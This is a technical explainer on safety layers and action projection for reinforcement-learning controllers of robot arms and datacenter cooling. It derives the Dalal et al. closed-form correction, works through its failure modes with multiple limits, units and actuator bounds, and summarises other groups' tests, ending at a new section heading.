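# Safety layers and action projection in reinforcement learning for robots and datacenter cooling

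## What problem does a safety layer address?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions on a system, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. On physical equipment, some of these trials may cause damage. One way to address this problem is a safety layer, a calculation that sits between the learned controller and the machine. It replaces any proposed action that would break a limit with the nearest action predicted to respect it. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed such a layer for use in robots and datacenter cooling.

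### Two control loops

In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues trained neural networks to move a robot arm with seven motorised joints. In the most direct of their 13 set-ups, the network output a torque for each joint 60 times a second. On the real arm, a low-level safety controller ran at 1,000 cycles a second and repeated the latest command until the next one arrived.

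Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists the limits for one current arm of this kind, the Franka Research 3. Each joint has a range of angles and a maximum speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Torque may not exceed 87 newton-metres in the first four joints or 12 in the last three. Breaking a condition listed as "necessary" aborts the motion at once. For torque commands, the necessary condition is that torque changes by no more than 1,000 newton-metres per second. The arm accepts a command every millisecond, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, so successive torques can differ by at most about 1 newton-metre.

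Direct torque control is the exception, though. In the more usual arrangement, which *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes, the network outputs a displacement $a$ from a reference posture $q_0$, and a faster motor controller turns it into a torque:

$$\tau = K_p(q_0 + a - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ and $\dot q$ are the joint's current angle and speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports a deployment of this type, in which position targets arrive 50 times a second and an inner torque loop runs 1,000 times a second. The inner loop clamps torques to their limits and caps their rate of change at 990 newton-metres per second, just under the manufacturer's limit.

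The cooling loop is far slower. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates that cooling uses around 30–40% of the energy in a typical datacenter, which is why people want to try learned controllers there. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) studies one that, every 15 minutes, picks the temperature and flow rate of the air that each air-conditioning unit supplies to the server hall. These are setpoints, target values that the equipment's own controls then carry out. The study limits the hall temperature to 32 °C, the highest that a common class of server tolerates. Above that, devices may shut down and interrupt the services running on them.

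Dalal and colleagues use the term *safety signals* for quantities that must stay within bounds, such as angles and torques on a robot or temperatures and pressures in a cooling plant.

### How a policy learns

The *state* $s$ is what the controller observes at a given moment. For Wang and colleagues it consists of the hall's temperature readings, the power draw of the cooling system and of the servers, and the outdoor temperature. The *action* $a$ is the list of numbers that the controller sends out. The system then moves to a new state $s'$, and the program receives a *reward* $r$, a single number that scores the step. The *policy* is the function, usually a neural network, that maps the state to an action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

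$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The program doesn't have the machine's equations, so it has to estimate from experience how a change in the policy would change the return. Most current methods do this with two networks, an actor and a critic, in what is called *actor-critic* training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) sets out this arrangement in a common notation. The actor is the policy. The *critic* is a learned estimate of the long-run reward that follows from a state, $V(s)$, or from an action in a state, $Q(s,a)$. After each recorded step, training moves $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards the target $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the policy's action in the new state. Information about a good or bad outcome thus spreads back from the state where it occurred to the states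 that lead there.

What the actor does with the critic depends on the type of policy. A *deterministic* policy gives one action per state, $a = \pi_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which both Dalal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used, adjusts the weights along

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\right]$$

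The second factor is the slope of the critic, which gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the predicted return. The first factor converts that direction into a change in the weights. TD3, a refinement of DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to compute its target, because a single critic tends to overestimate the return.

A *stochastic* policy outputs a probability distribution, and the program draws the action from it. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) follows

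$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where the *advantage* $\hat A$ estimates how much better the drawn action turned out than the critic's value for that state. Actions that beat the estimate become more probable. A2C never needs the slope of the critic with respect to the action, whereas DDPG and TD3 depend on it entirely. That difference becomes important once a projection alters the action on its way to the machine.

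### Why learning breaks limits

All of these methods need *exploration*. The program can only learn that an action is better than what it currently does by trying it, so A2C samples from its distribution and DDPG adds random noise to its output. The network's weights start out random, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that the robot acts almost randomly for a long period. On an arm that limits torque changes to 1 newton-metre per command, random torques will hit a limit very soon unless something smooths them.

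Wang and colleagues cite a study of air-conditioning control in which learning took 500,000 interactions to converge. At one action every 15 minutes, that would take about 14 years.

The most common remedy is *reward shaping*, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when the system enters an undesirable state but does not block any action. The first reward that Wang and colleagues tested is higher when the hall temperature is near a target, decreases with electricity use, and includes a penalty for every degree outside a band around the target. *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies reward shaping in robotics by computing contact forces at every simulation step and assigning negative rewards for forces above the limit. A separate rule clips the commanded joint speeds to respect the acceleration limits.

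Reward shaping can discourage violations only after some have happened, because a penalty enters training through the reward of a step the program actually took. Until the data contain such steps, the critic has no data from which to learn lower values for the actions that lead to them. One violation isn't enough, since its effect still has to work back through the earlier states. Dalal and colleagues point out that the program must violate the limits often enough for the negative effect to propagate.

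A penalty can also start well inside the limit, so that the program incurs it before doing any damage. Dalal and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks, two with a ball chasing a target inside a bounded region and two with a spaceship flying between walls. They applied the penalty within a margin of the boundary and tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23, on a scale where the ball's region was 1 unit wide. With every margin, a significant share of test episodes ended in a violation. The best margin varied between tasks with no visible pattern, and in the spaceship tasks the added penalty made the returns worse. They kept the penalty on the same scale as the original reward throughout, so a harsher one might have done better. But the program would still have to incur a harsher penalty before it could learn from it, and in the simulated datacenter of Wang and colleagues, violations during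 learning exceeded a thousand.

Shaping also offers no guarantee after training. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) class it as a *soft constraint*. They note that even when training succeeds, the reward may omit an important detail, or the policy may encounter states in operation that did not occur in training. They grant that shaping needs no model of the machine, which makes it a sensible choice where unsafe actions do little harm.

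Many robotics groups train in a simulator and move only the finished policy to the machine, so that violations during training do no physical harm. But Aljalbout and colleagues found that simulators rarely enforce limits on acceleration and jerk, so a policy can learn movements that break them. On the real arm, they had to add a filter and a rate limiter to every set-up except direct torque control, so the executed commands differed slightly from those in training. When they also put the rate limiter into the simulator, learning became much worse. They attribute this to the loss of the *Markov property*, the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next. A rate limiter's output also depends on the previous command, which their policies did not observe. A correction that depends only on the current state and the proposed action avoids this problem. For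 cooling plants, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists the lack of reliable simulators among the obstacles.

### A limit on average and a limit in every state

A large literature on safe reinforcement learning adds explicit limits to the problem, but it often adds a weaker kind of limit than a robot or a server hall needs. The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step incurs a cost $C$ as well as a reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost within a budget $d$:

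$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \le d$$

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with a *state-wise* constraint, which applies to every single step:

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every } t$$

For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. It must follow this rule every time, because a good average record does not make up for one dropped glass.

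The first formula limits only the average cost, so it can permit a full day of overheating. Suppose a cooling controller acts every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. The cost is 1 for each period above 32 °C, the total is undiscounted, and the limit is an average of one such period per day. A controller that keeps the hall within the temperature limit for 99 days and overheats it for the whole of the hundredth averages 0.96 such periods per day, so it complies. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) also objects that a policy can satisfy the constraint while certain states remain unsafe, because the expectation is taken over all the starting states.

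*FISAR* (2020) notes that a per-step constraint can be written as a cumulative one if each violation counts as 1 and the counts add up without discounting over a finite run. Setting the limit on the expected total to zero then rules out violations altogether. In practice, a training method that steers an average towards its limit will sometimes overshoot, and with a limit of zero every overshoot is a violation. Dalal and colleagues set aside *constrained policy optimization*, a well-known method of this kind, because it keeps a policy within its constraints only in expectation.

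Methods also differ in when safety must hold. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy is safe from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) draws the same distinction between safe deployment and safe exploration, and by default uses a limit on whole trajectories that must hold only at deployment. A safety layer instead aims to enforce a limit on every state from the start of training.

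### Projection, replacement and masking

Enforcing such a limit requires separating acceptable actions from unacceptable ones before the machine carries them out. The *safe action set* contains the actions judged to keep the system within its limits, given its current state. Markgraf and colleagues use a strict definition, under which an action belongs to the set only if the system can still satisfy the constraints at all later times. Krasowski and colleagues also distinguish safe actions from those that a given check can verify as safe. A sound check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject some safe ones.

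*Action projection* leaves a proposed action alone if it lies in the safe action set, and otherwise replaces it with the closest member of the set:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert_2^2$$

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences. If the set is convex (a straight line between any two of its members stays inside it), the closest point is unique. When an action combines different kinds of quantity, their scaling can change which point is closest, because a difference of one degree counts as much as a difference of one kilogram of air per second unless the designer rescales them.

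When the action is a single number, projection simply clips it to the safe range. Wang and colleagues use a simplified model in which the hall settles, by the end of a control period, at the supply-air temperature plus a rise proportional to the servers' power and inversely proportional to the airflow. Suppose the airflow is fixed and the rise is 10 °C. To keep the hall at or below 32 °C, the supply air must be no warmer than 22 °C. If the cooling units can deliver air from 14 to 26 °C, the safe range is 14 to 22 °C. The safety layer would lower a proposed 25 °C to 22 °C but leave a proposed 20 °C unchanged. If the servers work harder and the rise grows to 12 °C, the upper limit drops to 20 °C.

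The torque clamp in *Tune to Learn* is the same operation on an interval that never moves. Had the designers wanted to enforce the torque limit $\tau_{\max}$ on the position command instead, the formula for the motor controller gives the safe interval for one joint at the moment of the command:

$$q - q_0 + \frac{K_d\,\dot q - \tau_{\max}}{K_p} \;\le\; a \;\le\; q - q_0 + \frac{K_d\,\dot q + \tau_{\max}}{K_p}$$

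This interval slides along as the joint moves, so a command that is harmless in one posture can be excessive in another.

Krasowski and colleagues compare projection with two other ways of enforcing a safe action set. *Action replacement* replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action that need not resemble it, either from a fallback controller or drawn at random from the set. *Action masking* restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. With a short list of discrete options, masking removes the unsafe ones and rescales the remaining probabilities. For continuous actions, they propose shrinking the full range of outputs to fit the safe range, but their formula requires the two ranges to share a midpoint. In the cooling example, the full range has its midpoint at 20, so masking could use only the interval from 18 to 22 and would exclude the safe temperatures below 18.

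| Proposed supply air | Projection | Replacement, fallback at 14 °C | Masking into 18–22 °C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 14 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |
| 16 °C | 16 °C | 16 °C | 18.7 °C |

Projection changes the policy's proposed action the least, which saves money in cooling because a fallback of 14 °C would chill the hall far more than necessary. But it needs a meaningful distance between actions, which discrete options often lack, and it has to find the nearest safe action within the time available. Where computing the safe action set takes too long, Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback controller as the only feasible option. The three methods also affect exploration differently. Under a stochastic policy, projection moves all the probability of unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe action set. Random replacement spreads that probability evenly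 across the set, and masking keeps the shape of the original distribution on a smaller scale.

Industrial plants often already have a cruder way to replace actions. When a reading reaches a warning level, a conservative controller takes over until the system is well clear of its limits. Wang and colleagues object that if the controller waits until the system is in the unsafe region, each takeover involves at least one unsafe state, and that frequent interruptions may hamper learning. Dalal and colleagues keep the backup controller and present their safety layer partly as a way to make takeovers rarer. The layer must predict an action's effect before the machine carries it out, and it does this using a model fitted to logged data.

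## How is an unsafe action corrected?

The fitted model was the new part of Dalal and colleagues' method. OptLayer, a 2017 safety layer for robot arms, relied on constraints that experts had worked out by hand. Several groups have since extended or tested the Dalal method.

### Predicting the safety signal

Let $c(s)$ be the current reading of a safety signal, such as a temperature, and let $s'$ be the state that follows the action $a$. The model is

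$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

Here $g(s)$ is a list of sensitivities, each giving the change in the signal per unit of one component of the action. A separate small neural network for each safety signal computes $g$ from the state, so the sensitivities can differ between a cool hall and a hot one. In any one state, the prediction is a linear function of the action, which keeps the later correction simple.

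The training data are single transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. Training picks the network weights $w$ that minimise the squared prediction error over the log $D$:

$$\min_w \sum_{(s,a,s')\in D}\Big(c(s') - c(s) - g(s;w)^\top a\Big)^2$$

This formula doesn't depend on who chose the actions or why. This is useful because many methods for learning safely from logs need the previous operator's decision rule as a probability distribution. People or complicated software usually ran the plant before, and nobody can write down their rule in that form. Dalal and colleagues don't need the distribution because they predict only one step ahead, for systems in which an action shows its effect quickly.

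The log has to contain varied actions. Suppose that whenever the hall was in a certain state, the old controller raised the supply-air temperature by 2 °C and cut the airflow by 0.5 kg per second, and the hall then warmed by 1.9 °C. Sensitivities of 0.8 to supply-air temperature and −0.6 to airflow fit these records exactly, but so do 0.95 and 0, which would mean that airflow has no effect. More records of the same kind can't show which pair is right.

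Dalal and colleagues found in simulations that holding one random action fixed for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at each step, lowered the model's prediction error but made the safety layer perform worse. A low prediction error on the logged data is therefore poor evidence that the layer will work.

Their networks had one hidden layer of 10 neurons. They trained the networks once, before reinforcement learning began, and found no benefit in continuing afterwards. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit that includes the method, instead trains the model alongside the policy, on the grounds that a changing policy reaches states that an old log does not cover. It starts with a warm-up period so that a half-trained model does not make meaningless corrections.

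### The nearest safe action

With the linear model in place, projection becomes a *quadratic program*, the minimisation of a squared distance subject to linear limits:

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac12\lVert \tilde a - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top \tilde a \le c_i^{\max}\ \text{ for every signal } i$$

With a single limit, a flat boundary divides the possible actions into a safe side and an unsafe side. The shortest way back from the unsafe side is at right angles to the boundary, which is the direction of $g$.

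The length of that step follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for whether a point solves a constrained minimisation problem. They introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ for the limit and require, besides the limit itself, that

$$\tilde a - a + \lambda g = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,\big(c + g^\top\tilde a - c^{\max}\big) = 0$$

The left-hand equation gives $\tilde a = a - \lambda g$. The right-hand one leaves two possibilities. Either $\lambda$ is zero and the action stays as it was, or the corrected action lies exactly on the limit. In the latter case, substituting $a - \lambda g$ for $\tilde a$ gives $c + g^\top a - \lambda g^\top g = c^{\max}$. Solving for $\lambda$ covers both cases in one formula:

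$$\lambda = \left[\frac{c + g^\top a - c^{\max}}{g^\top g}\right]_+ \qquad\qquad a_{\text{safe}} = a - \lambda g$$

The brackets with the plus sign replace any negative value by zero. The numerator is the amount by which the prediction exceeds the limit.

For example, let the hall be at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C and sensitivities $g = (0.8, -0.6)$. The policy proposes $a = (2, -0.5)$, that is, 2 °C warmer supply air and 0.5 kg per second less airflow. The predicted temperature is

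$$26 + 0.8\times 2 + (-0.6)\times(-0.5) = 27.9$$

The overshoot is 0.9 °C. Since $g^\top g = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, the multiplier is also 0.9, and the corrected action is

$$(2,\,-0.5) - 0.9\times(0.8,\,-0.6) = (1.28,\ 0.04)$$

The new prediction is $26 + 1.024 - 0.024 = 27.0$, exactly at the limit. The layer allowed part of the warming and changed the cut in airflow to a slight increase.

The correction takes a few multiplications, which Dalal and colleagues say can be written in three lines of code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) timed it on a desktop computer in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. A policy took 0.8 milliseconds per decision with the safety layer and 0.5 milliseconds without it.

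A more flexible model would take both the state and the action as inputs to one neural network, so its predictions could be nonlinear in the action. Dalal and colleagues tried this first, using gradient descent to search for an action that minimized the sum of its distance from the proposed action and a penalty for predicted violations. The search found safe actions, but it was slow, could stop at a local minimum and needed a hand-tuned penalty weight for every limit. Zhang and colleagues built a layer with a similar search, capped at 20 steps, and measured 2.5 milliseconds per decision. That would be too slow for a robot arm that needs a command every millisecond, but the delay would not matter for a cooling plant.

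### Change without any action

The model has no term for what happens when the controller does nothing, so if $a = 0$, it predicts that the signal will stay the same. This is correct for a ball whose velocity is the action, but wrong for a spaceship, which keeps moving towards the wall at its current speed when its engines are off.

In the cooling example, suppose the servers become busier and will warm the hall by 1.5 °C over the next period if the setpoints stay the same. The model predicts 26 °C for the zero action, so the layer allows it, and the hall reaches 27.5 °C.

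The omission can do more harm when the action is an absolute setpoint. Suppose that in the simplified server hall of Wang and colleagues, the servers add 10 °C to the supply-air temperature and the hall is at 30 °C. The hall temperature will then change by the new setpoint minus 20, so the true sensitivity to the setpoint is 1. But the model must predict zero change at a setpoint of 0 °C. Fitted to setpoints spread evenly from 14 to 26 °C, it gives a sensitivity of about 0.03. It would predict 30.8 °C for a setpoint of 26 °C, which would actually heat the hall to 36 °C. Expressing the action as a change from the current setpoint avoids this error as long as the hall temperature has settled.

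The general remedy is a *drift term* $d(s)$, the change expected under a zero action:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + d(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The closed-form correction still applies, with $d(s)$ added to the numerator. With a drift of 1.5 °C, the original proposal of $(2, -0.5)$ gives a predicted temperature of 29.4 °C and a multiplier of 2.4. The corrected action is $(0.08, 0.94)$, which removes nearly all the proposed warming of the supply air and raises the airflow by almost 1 kg per second.

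More recent layers built on physical equations routinely include a term that does not depend on the action. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives the same projection for a limit on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall over time. Its limit contains one part that depends on the motor torques and one that does not. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) predict the tilt of a four-rotor drone one step ahead and likewise put everything independent of the torque into a separate term.

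### Several limits at once

A server hall has many temperature sensors and a robot has many joints, so an action may have to satisfy many limits. To keep the closed-form solution, Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one limit is *active*, meaning that it has a positive multiplier at the solution. Their layer computes a multiplier for each limit separately and applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. They consider this reasonable for an object moving among obstacles, since only one obstacle is closest at a time.

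The layer can fail at a corner, where two limits meet. Suppose the limits are $a_1 \le 1$ and $a_2 \le 1$, and the policy proposes $(2, 3)$. The multipliers are 1 and 2, so the layer corrects only $a_2$, which has the larger multiplier, and outputs $(2, 1)$. This action still breaks the limit on $a_1$. The true projection is $(1, 1)$.

The published formula can also go wrong when the assumption holds. Suppose the action is a single number, and each unit raises a temperature by 1 °C, with 1 °C left before its limit, and a pressure by 0.1 bar, with 0.15 bar left. The temperature limit therefore allows at most 1 unit and the pressure limit at most 1.5. If the policy proposes 3, the nearest safe action is 1, where only the temperature limit is active. The formula divides by the square of each sensitivity, so it gives a multiplier of 2 for the temperature but 15 for the pressure, which has the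 smaller sensitivity. Because the pressure has the larger multiplier, the layer would correct for it, output 1.5 and overheat the hall.

The error comes from a step in the proof that evaluates the inactive limits at the proposed action instead of the corrected one. An easy fix is to multiply each $\lambda$ by the length of its $g$ and correct for the limit with the largest result. This product is the distance from the proposed action to the limit's boundary, here 2 and 1.5. The fix works when one limit is enough to determine the projection, because no other limit can then be farther away. The experiments probably didn't expose the problem because all their signals were distances to walls, with sensitivities of similar size. Sensitivities may differ widely in a plant that measures temperatures and pressures, so the error could appear there.

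Dalal and colleagues suggest merging limits that intersect, for example by modelling the smaller of two wall distances as one signal. They tried this with two limits in their simplest task and got similar results. But a single $g(s)$ cannot describe a corner, where the action determines which limit it would break.

Solving the full quadratic program removes the need for the assumption. When there are few limits, a program can go through every combination of limits that might be active. For each one it treats those limits as equalities, solves a small set of linear equations and checks the result. For the proposal $(2, 3)$ there are four combinations:

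| Limits treated as equalities | Resulting action | Multipliers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 3) | none | Breaks both limits |
| $a_1 \le 1$ | (1, 3) | 1 | Breaks the limit on $a_2$ |
| $a_2 \le 1$ | (2, 1) | 2 | Breaks the limit on $a_1$ |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 | Satisfies both, no negative multiplier |

Cesareo and colleagues use this method on a simulated drone. The action, a torque about three axes, must satisfy five constraints: four tilt limits and a condition that makes the drone's rotation die down. Because the action has three dimensions, at most three independent constraints can be active together, so there are 26 possible combinations of active constraints. A computer can check all of them at once for thousands of simulated drones in parallel.

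The count grows quickly and would be 9,908 for a seven-joint arm with 14 limits, so larger problems need a solver that adds and drops limits step by step. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) uses one for three simulated vehicles that must not collide. The assumption that only one limit is active at a time fails there, because if vehicle A is about to hit vehicle B, then B is also about to hit A, and both limits become active together.

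Correcting for one limit at a time can fail because a later correction can undo an earlier one. Suppose the limits are $a_2 \le 0$ and $a_1 \le a_2$, and the proposal is $(1, 0.5)$. Correcting for $a_2 \le 0$ gives $(1, 0)$. Correcting that for $a_1 \le a_2$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which breaks the limit on $a_2$ again. The true projection is $(0, 0)$.

Cesareo and colleagues tested a similar sequence, which corrected the tilt, scaled down the whole torque to satisfy the damping condition, and then checked the tilt again. In a test where the drone started far from a circular path it had not flown in training, the mean sideways error was 0.352 m with this sequence and 0.042 m with the joint solution. They attribute the larger error to the scaling, which reduced the torque towards zero just when the drone needed it most.

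### Actuator bounds and missing solutions

The quadratic program of Dalal and colleagues limits the safety signals but not the action itself, whereas real fans and motors have a maximum. Clipping the action to its range after the projection can undo the correction. Suppose the fans in the cooling example already run at full speed, so the airflow cannot increase. Clipping then changes the layer's action from $(1.28, 0.04)$ to $(1.28, 0)$, and the predicted temperature is 27.02 °C. The excess is tiny here, but it grows with the amount of extra airflow that clipping removes. Adding the range to the quadratic program as additional limits gives $(1.25, 0)$, with a predicted temperature of exactly 27 °C. Two limits are now active, so the one-limit formula no longer applies.

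When actions are bounded, there may be no action that meets the safety limit. For example, if the hall is already at 28 °C, the fans are at full speed and the supply air can cool by at most 1 °C in one step, the lowest predicted temperature is 27.2 °C, which is still above the limit. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* describes its closed-form projection as always feasible, but that is true only if the action is unbounded and has some effect on the limited quantity.

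Sheebaelhamd and colleagues handle such cases with *slack variables*. Each limit may give way by an amount $\varepsilon_i \ge 0$, at a price:

$$\min_{\tilde a,\,\varepsilon}\ \lVert\tilde a - a\rVert^2 + \rho\sum_i \varepsilon_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top\tilde a \le c_i^{\max} + \varepsilon_i$$

If the penalty weight $\rho$ exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier of the original problem, this program gives the ordinary projection whenever one exists and loosens the limits only when none does. The paper sets $\rho$ to 1,000 by inspection. In normal operation, neither the strict nor the loosened version had a collision in 10 repetitions of 8,000 episodes. The paper recommends the loosened version for vehicles that start in an unsafe position or are pushed around by random disturbances.

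The form of the price makes a real difference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) charges for the square of the slack, which keeps the closed form for a single limit. In the notation used here, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{[\,c + g^\top a - c^{\max}]_+}{g^\top g + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how uncertain the learned prediction is and $\lambda_s$ is a fixed penalty weight. A small violation costs almost nothing when squared, so this layer never removes the whole overshoot, even if a fully safe action is available. With $\sigma^2/\lambda_s = 0.25$, the proposal $(2, -0.5)$ would end at 27.18 °C instead of 27. The layer also corrects less when the prediction is more uncertain. That avoids large corrections based on a bad model, but where a violation does damage, a designer would normally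 want more caution under uncertainty.

Finding a solution also doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within its limits. In a stress test, Cesareo and colleagues started their drone far from its path. The exact solver found a solution at every step, yet the drone rolled as far as 99.9°, against a limit of 60°. A faster approximate solver kept the maximum to 71.5°, so imprecise projection was evidently not the cause. Their five limits do not include the motors' maximum torque, so some solutions may have been impossible to carry out. They do not report whether this happened.

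### The closest action depends on the units

Suppose the designer instead measures the airflow in the cooling example in tenths of a kilogram per second. The proposal becomes $(2, -5)$ and the sensitivities become $(0.8, -0.06)$. The formula gives $(0.88, -4.92)$, or 0.88 °C of warming and a 0.49 kg per second cut in airflow. In the old units, the layer allowed 1.28 °C of warming and cancelled the cut. Both corrections lead to exactly 27 °C but use different amounts of electricity.

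A common convention is to rescale every action component to run from −1 to 1, as Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) do in *GUARD*, a set of simulated robot tests. This rescaling is simple and treats a change of a tenth of one actuator's range as equivalent to a tenth of another's, but it is unrelated to the downsides of the corrections.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, derive the weights from the critic instead. They replace the squared distance with $(\tilde a - a)^\top W(\tilde a - a)$, where $W$ describes how sharply the predicted return falls as the action moves away from the policy's choice. The layer then makes most of the correction in directions where the predicted return falls slowly. They prove that this gives the safe action with the highest return if the return is exactly a quadratic function of the action and peaks at the policy's choice. A learned critic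 may not have this shape, so they add terms to its training that push it towards one that does. The safety argument is the same for either distance because the set of safe actions is the same.

### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on the same four tasks as reward shaping. In the two Ball tasks, one along a line and one in a cube, the policy sets the ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps every 2 seconds. The policy sees only a noisy estimate of the target's position. In the two Spaceship tasks, the policy fires thrusters to reach a fixed target, either in a corridor between two walls or in an arena with four. It earns 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before. The tasks are meant to resemble real equipment. Heat flow follows the same type of equation as the ball's motion, and a robot arm or pumped water has inertia like the spaceship.

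For each task, they fitted the linear models to 1,000 recorded episodes of random actions. They then trained a policy with DDPG alone, with DDPG plus the safety layer, and with DDPG plus the penalty margin that had worked best in that task. They ran each version with 10 random seeds.

With the safety layer, there were no violations in any task with any seed. The layer also sped up learning. In the Ball tasks, the agent with the layer reached the highest return, much faster than the other versions. In the Spaceship tasks, it was the only version that learned to reach the target. During training in the corridor, the layer intervened less and less often as the policy learned to avoid the walls by itself.

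These are strong results, but several features of the set-up helped to produce them.

Dalal and colleagues gave the layer tighter limits than the task required. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1, but the layer used limits of 0.1 and 0.9, which enclose only about half the volume of the cube in the 3D task. The spaceship's layer kept a gap of 0.05 from each wall, in a corridor 1 unit wide. Zero violations means that nothing crossed the outer limits, though the objects may well have crossed the inner ones. The spaceship needs the gap because its model has no drift term. The layer doesn't account for the ship's speed until the ship is inside the gap, and only then does the formula require thrust away from the wall. The tighter limits didn't reduce reward in the Ball tasks, because the target always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8. In a datacenter, where the cheapest operating point often lies close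 to the temperature limit, every degree of margin would increase electricity use.

Every episode ended at the first violation, which slowed learning in the two versions without the safety layer. A spaceship that touches a wall goes back to the start without receiving the reward. Dalal and colleagues attribute the poor learning without the layer to these frequent restarts. They defend the rule as a stand-in for the backup controller that takes over in a real plant, which is a fair comparison. But the layer's gain in learning speed then depends on how disruptive a takeover is, and it would be smaller in a task that continued after a violation.

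The published violation counts come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode. Dalal and colleagues describe the constraints as never violated during training, but the plots do not count violations in the training episodes themselves. The difference matters because DDPG adds exploration noise to actions during training. If the noise is added after the projection, as in the algorithm that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues print, the executed action can leave the safe set again. The counts also exclude the 1,000 random episodes at the start, which could end in violations too. A plant with years of logs might not need that phase if the logs are varied enough.

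### Tests by other groups

Other groups have since run the method on simulated tasks that its inventors did not choose, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues added it to TD3 in six tasks and measured the share of steps with a violation once training had finished:

| Task | TD3 alone | TD3 with safety layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9% | 7.0% |
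| Drone following a path | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The layer reduced the rate in every task, though hardly at all for the point robot, and the rate never came close to zero. But the test put the layer at a disadvantage, because the method assumes a quantity that changes smoothly, like a distance or a temperature. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that needs no knowledge of the task, so they used a signal that is 1 in an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. This signal stays at 0 until a violation occurs, so a linear model has almost no slope to learn. The figures probably understate how well the layer works with a smooth quantity.

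In the GUARD tests, Zhao and colleagues found that the linear model worked very well for robots with few actuators, such as a drone and a three-joint arm. It became inaccurate on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints, and violations rose considerably. They attribute this to the robot's strongly nonlinear dynamics.

The layer does better on the simpler problem of balancing a pole on a cart, but *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reports that reward shaping performed equally well there after learning. Both methods had far fewer violations than a policy without protection. This suggests that reward shaping failed in the Ball and Spaceship tasks partly because of the tasks themselves. The review also found that the layer needed careful tuning, especially of the slack, which determines how early the layer reacts to an approaching limit. On the same kind of problem, *safe-control-gym*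 (2021) compared the layer with two controllers that start from a rough physical model of the cart. All three eventually stayed within the limits about equally well, but the safety layer needed many more training examples.

Zhang and colleagues name two causes of the remaining violations in their tests. One is the error of the linear model, which better data or a drift term can reduce. The other is that the layer checks only one step ahead. A car that is still clear of an obstacle but moving too fast to stop passes this check, and at the next step there may be no safe action left to project onto.

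## When does correcting one action keep the system safe?

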